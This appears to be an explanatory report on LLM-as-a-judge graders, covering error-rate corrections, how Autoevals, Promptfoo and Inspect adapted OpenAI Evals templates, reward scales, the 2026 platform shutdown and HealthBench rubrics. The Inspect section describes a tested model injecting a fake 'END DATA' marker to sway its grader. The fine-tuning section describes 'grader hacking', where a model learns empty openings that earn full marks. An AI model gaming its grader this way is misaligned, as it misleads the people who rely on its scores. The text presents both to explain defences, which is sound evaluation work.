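The grader also multiplies true differences between systems by the denominator, 0.55, so a lead of 10 points appears as 5.5. A lenient grader therefore inflates scores and makes improvements harder to see. The metascore can still be high despite both problems if most of the labelled answers are right. This grader's metascore would be 0.93 on a set in which 95% of the answers are right, but 0.78 on an evenly split set.

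The two error rates are themselves estimates, so their uncertainty adds to that of the corrected score. Suppose the eval has 1,000 answers, and the author measured the error rates on 50 right and 50 wrong ones. Two standard errors either side of the uncorrected score gives a range of 0.775 to 0.825, which excludes the true value. For the corrected score, the range is 0.61 to 0.84. Even a million test questions would narrow that only to 0.62 to 0.83, but measuring the error rates with ten times as many labels would roughly halve its width.

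Inspect Evals is a collection of evals hosted by the UK government. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends starting with 50 to 100 trusted labels, from people or a stronger grader, to calibrate a grader. The Inspect Evals tool then fits a curve from the grader's scores to the trusted ones and reports confidence intervals that account for both sampling error and errors in the curve. If the intervals are too wide to separate the systems being compared, the guidelines recommend collecting more labels.

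With a yes-or-no grader, that curve reduces to two numbers: the share of passed answers that are right and the share of failed answers that are right. Both depend on how good the tested model is, so it isn't safe to reuse a weak model's numbers for a strong one. The error rates in the formula above are safer to reuse, but not indefinitely. A newer model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The grader would then reject fewer than 60% of them, and the corrected score would be too high. In that case, the author needs fresh labels on the new model's answers.

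## Which later tools adopted the templates, and what they changed

Several evaluation tools now include graders that use nearly the same questions as `fact`, `closedqa` and `battle` but score the replies differently. The clearest case of borrowing is *Autoevals*, Braintrust's library of ready-made graders. Braintrust credits OpenAI Evals as the source of many of them but doesn't say which. Battle, Closed QA, Humor, Security and SQL share their names with OpenAI's templates, and Factuality uses the five choices from `fact`.

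Braintrust's Autoevals mainly changed how people run the graders. OpenAI's framework runs a whole eval from its registry, whereas an Autoevals user passes in one question, one answer and one expected answer, and gets back a score from 0 to 1, usually with the grader's reasoning. Braintrust said it did this because existing frameworks made it hard to debug individual outputs. A developer can edit the grading prompt and immediately see whether the verdict on a single puzzling answer changes.

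Promptfoo's factuality check, which also credits OpenAI, takes the same three inputs as `fact`, according to Promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality*.

### The same ten verdicts under two scales

`fact` doesn't assign scores to its answer letters, so Promptfoo and Autoevals each had to choose their own. By default, Promptfoo gives 1 for every letter except D, which gets 0. Autoevals gives only partial credit to an answer that is a subset (0.4) or superset (0.6) of the reference answer. *Challenge 6.3*, a programming tutorial that builds its own factuality scorer, uses the same five scores as Autoevals but doesn't mention Autoevals.

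Suppose a grader reads ten answers and returns three As, two Bs, three Cs, one D and one E:

| Choice | Verdicts | Points in Autoevals | Points in Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (subset) | 3 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 3 |
| B (superset) | 2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 |
| C (same details) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D (disagreement) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E (harmless difference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.64** | **0.90** |

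The gap of 26 points comes entirely from the five answers that left something out or added something.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. A model whose ten answers are all correct but incomplete gets ten As, which average 0.40 in Autoevals and 1.00 in Promptfoo. A model with six Cs and four Ds, meaning that four of its answers contradict the reference, averages 0.60 in both. Autoevals therefore ranks the second model higher, while Promptfoo ranks the first higher.

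Promptfoo lets users change the score for each verdict. One of its examples lowers B to 0.8 and E to 0.7 but leaves A at 1, which would give the ten verdicts an average of 0.83. The pass rate would stay at 90%, because any score above zero counts as a pass. This example penalises additions but not omissions, whereas Autoevals penalises omissions more heavily. Lowering B makes sense if the concern is invented detail, like the novelist mother in the Lovelace example.

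An Autoevals average can easily be misread as a share of correct answers. In *feat(rag): entire document context with attachments*, a change to an example notebook for Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building AI applications, developers tested ways of giving a model technical documentation. Putting the full text in the prompt scored 0.6, against 0.3 for the model alone. But the 0.6 came from four answers that each scored 0.6, the score for a superset. Under Promptfoo's defaults, the same verdicts would have averaged 1.0. If the 0.3 covers the same four questions, it could come from two supersets and two contradictions, or from three incomplete answers and one contradiction.

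At least one of the four verdicts also looks wrong. The question was how a piece of training software saves memory, and the reference answer described one of its steps as optional. The model's answer left out that detail and added a remark about the loss of speed. The grader's output mentioned the omission, but then stated that the answer included everything in the reference and gave the verdict B. The `fact` template has no letter for an answer that, like this one, only partly overlaps with the reference.

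Promptfoo also asks the grader for a JSON object with separate fields for the letter and the reason, so the software no longer has to find the letter in free prose. The letter still comes before the reason, as it does under OpenAI's `classify_cot` setting. Promptfoo's default grader, GPT-5, reasons before it writes its reply, which should make up for that order. A user who switches to a model without that ability could write a custom prompt that asks for the reason first.

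### Inspect's graders

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open-source testing framework, seems likely to have copied from OpenAI's templates. One example template in AISI's guide *Model Grading* places the task and the submission between markers reading "BEGIN DATA" and "END DATA", as OpenAI's prompts do, but the guide doesn't mention OpenAI Evals.

The `model_graded_qa` grader works much like `closedqa`. Its prompt includes a question, an answer and a criterion, and the grader reasons before giving a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect). `model_graded_fact` is less like `fact` than its name suggests. It also uses C and I, but checks only whether the output includes a given fact, so a correct answer with a false addition could still pass. Both graders can also give partial credit, which counts as 0.5 by default.

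Inspect lets the eval author name a separate grader. If the author doesn't, the model under test grades itself, as apparently happened in OpenAI's `spider-sql` run. Inspect has a setting that makes it stop with an error instead, and using it seems wise.

The author can also name several graders and have them vote. A grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. If three graders each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right in

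$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of cases. Language models often make the same mistakes, however, and a panel whose members all fail on the same answers is no better than one grader. With partial credit switched on, three graders can also return three different grades, which leaves the answer without a score.

AISI has also done more than OpenAI's templates did to stop a tested model from influencing its own grade. A model could end its answer with a fake "END DATA" marker and a line saying the answer is correct, which a grader might mistake for part of its instructions. Inspect's default prompts now add a random code to each genuine marker and tell the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. Inspect generates the code after the model has answered, so the model can't include it. Inspect also reads only the last grade in the grader's reply,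 in case the grader quotes a fake grade from the answer while reasoning.

These codes make every grading prompt slightly different, so Inspect can't reuse stored replies. Grading the same answers again may therefore give different results. Graders can be inconsistent anyway, because many models generate text partly at random. AISI suggests lowering that randomness where the model supports it, and repeating the run to see how much the grades vary.

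### OpenAI's hosted graders

OpenAI's own successor, the hosted Evals platform, kept the fixed list of choices in its `label_model` graders. The eval writer lists the labels and specifies which count as a pass. A hosted version of the `security` template could count only "No" as a pass, which would make it harder to overlook that "Yes" is the bad result.

A `score_model` grader instead returns a number within a range set by the author, who can also set a pass mark. OpenAI treats any reply that isn't a number as a 0. Inspect leaves an answer unscored if it can't read the grade, and excludes it from the average. Suppose a grader passes 72 answers out of 100, fails 18 and gives an unreadable verdict on 10. The score is 0.72 if the unreadable verdicts count as 0, and 0.80 if they are left out.

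The larger change was that developers could now use a grader to train a model as well as test it. In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers a question, the grader scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this many times. OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because a pass or fail doesn't show which changes helped.

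A grader's errors do more harm in training than in testing, because training can teach a model to trigger even a rare error repeatedly. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any answer that opens with a certain phrase, and 1% of a model's answers happen to do so. In an ordinary test, this inflates the score by at most one percentage point. Now suppose the model gets 40% of questions right and is trained against that grader. Answering honestly scores about 0.4 on average, while using the phrase scores 1.0 every time. Once the model happens to use the phrase, training will push it to use it in every answer. The score then approaches 1.0 even if the model has stopped answering the questions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a real case in which a model learned to produce only empty openings.

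OpenAI calls this "grader hacking" and suggests looking for models that score well with the grader but badly with human experts. It also lets developers combine several graders with a formula during fine-tuning, which can block only the shortcuts they have thought of. For instance, multiplying a model grader's score by the result of a code check could give empty answers a 0, whatever score the model grader gave them.

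### The 2026 shutdown

OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it was retiring the hosted platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the platform would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's guide to the platform still gave that shutdown date on 24 November, so the shutdown probably went ahead on time. Fine-tuning has a separate timetable, and active existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

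OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement for Evals. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how to manually rebuild prompts, test cases and scoring rules in a Promptfoo settings file. The recommendation isn't neutral, because OpenAI had announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which the guide doesn't mention. Users may still find Promptfoo a reasonable choice, since it is open source and can test models from other companies.

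OpenAI advises users to validate any rebuilt model grader before using it to decide whether a new version of their software has got worse. With the ten verdicts above, a team that switched from scores like those in Autoevals to Promptfoo's defaults would see its score rise from 0.64 to 0.90 without any improvement in its model. The team could detect the difference by running both graders on the same stored answers, but only if it saved the old verdicts before the platform closed.

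The shutdown doesn't affect the open-source repository, which anyone with a copy can still run. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository had 16,057 stars (which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again) and 2,697 forks (copies made under other accounts) in May 2025. These figures show interest more than use. At that point, the repository had last been changed on 18 December 2024, and its README already directed visitors to the hosted dashboard.

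A bigger problem for anyone who wants to reproduce old results is that OpenAI scheduled `gpt-3.5-turbo` and `gpt-4`, the models in the repository's examples, for removal on 23 October 2026. Repeating the `spider-sql` run now means using a different grader, so a new model's score isn't directly comparable with the old 0.8. A direct comparison would require regrading the old answers with the new grader, which is possible only if the author kept them.

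### From one criterion to detailed rubrics

The idea behind `closedqa`, judging one criterion at a time, has developed into long rubrics written by experts. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on 5,000 conversations about health. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for what a good response should include or avoid. GPT-4.1 judges separately whether a response meets each criterion that applies to it.

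Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A response's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned. Imagine a conversation about chest pain with three criteria: advising the user to call an ambulance (10 points), asking when the pain began (5 points) and recommending an unsafe dose of a drug (−8 points). A response that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends the unsafe dose would score

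$$\frac{10 - 8}{10 + 5} \approx 0.13$$

HealthBench combines the verdicts for each response, a step `closedqa` leaves to the eval's author, and gives serious errors more weight. Its negative criteria can also catch false or dangerous additions, which `fact` tends to miss, if a physician anticipated them.

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%. Arora and colleagues also compared the grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' judgments of whether responses met certain criteria. It reached a macro F1 score of 0.71. This measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader that always answered "met" couldn't score above 0.5. The researchers scored physicians against one another in the same way, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes, such as emergencies and responding under uncertainty.

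That test covered 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed on and that apply to many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria apply to only one conversation, and the grader may be more or less accurate on those. Using an OpenAI model as the grader may also create a conflict of interest, because the benchmark compares OpenAI's models with others, although narrow questions about specific content leave less room for self-preference than asking which answer is better.

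Newer benchmarks still break judgments into separate criteria. *EmbodiSafety*, a 2026 benchmark on physical risks, uses far fewer criteria than HealthBench, so experts need less effort to check the grader on each one.
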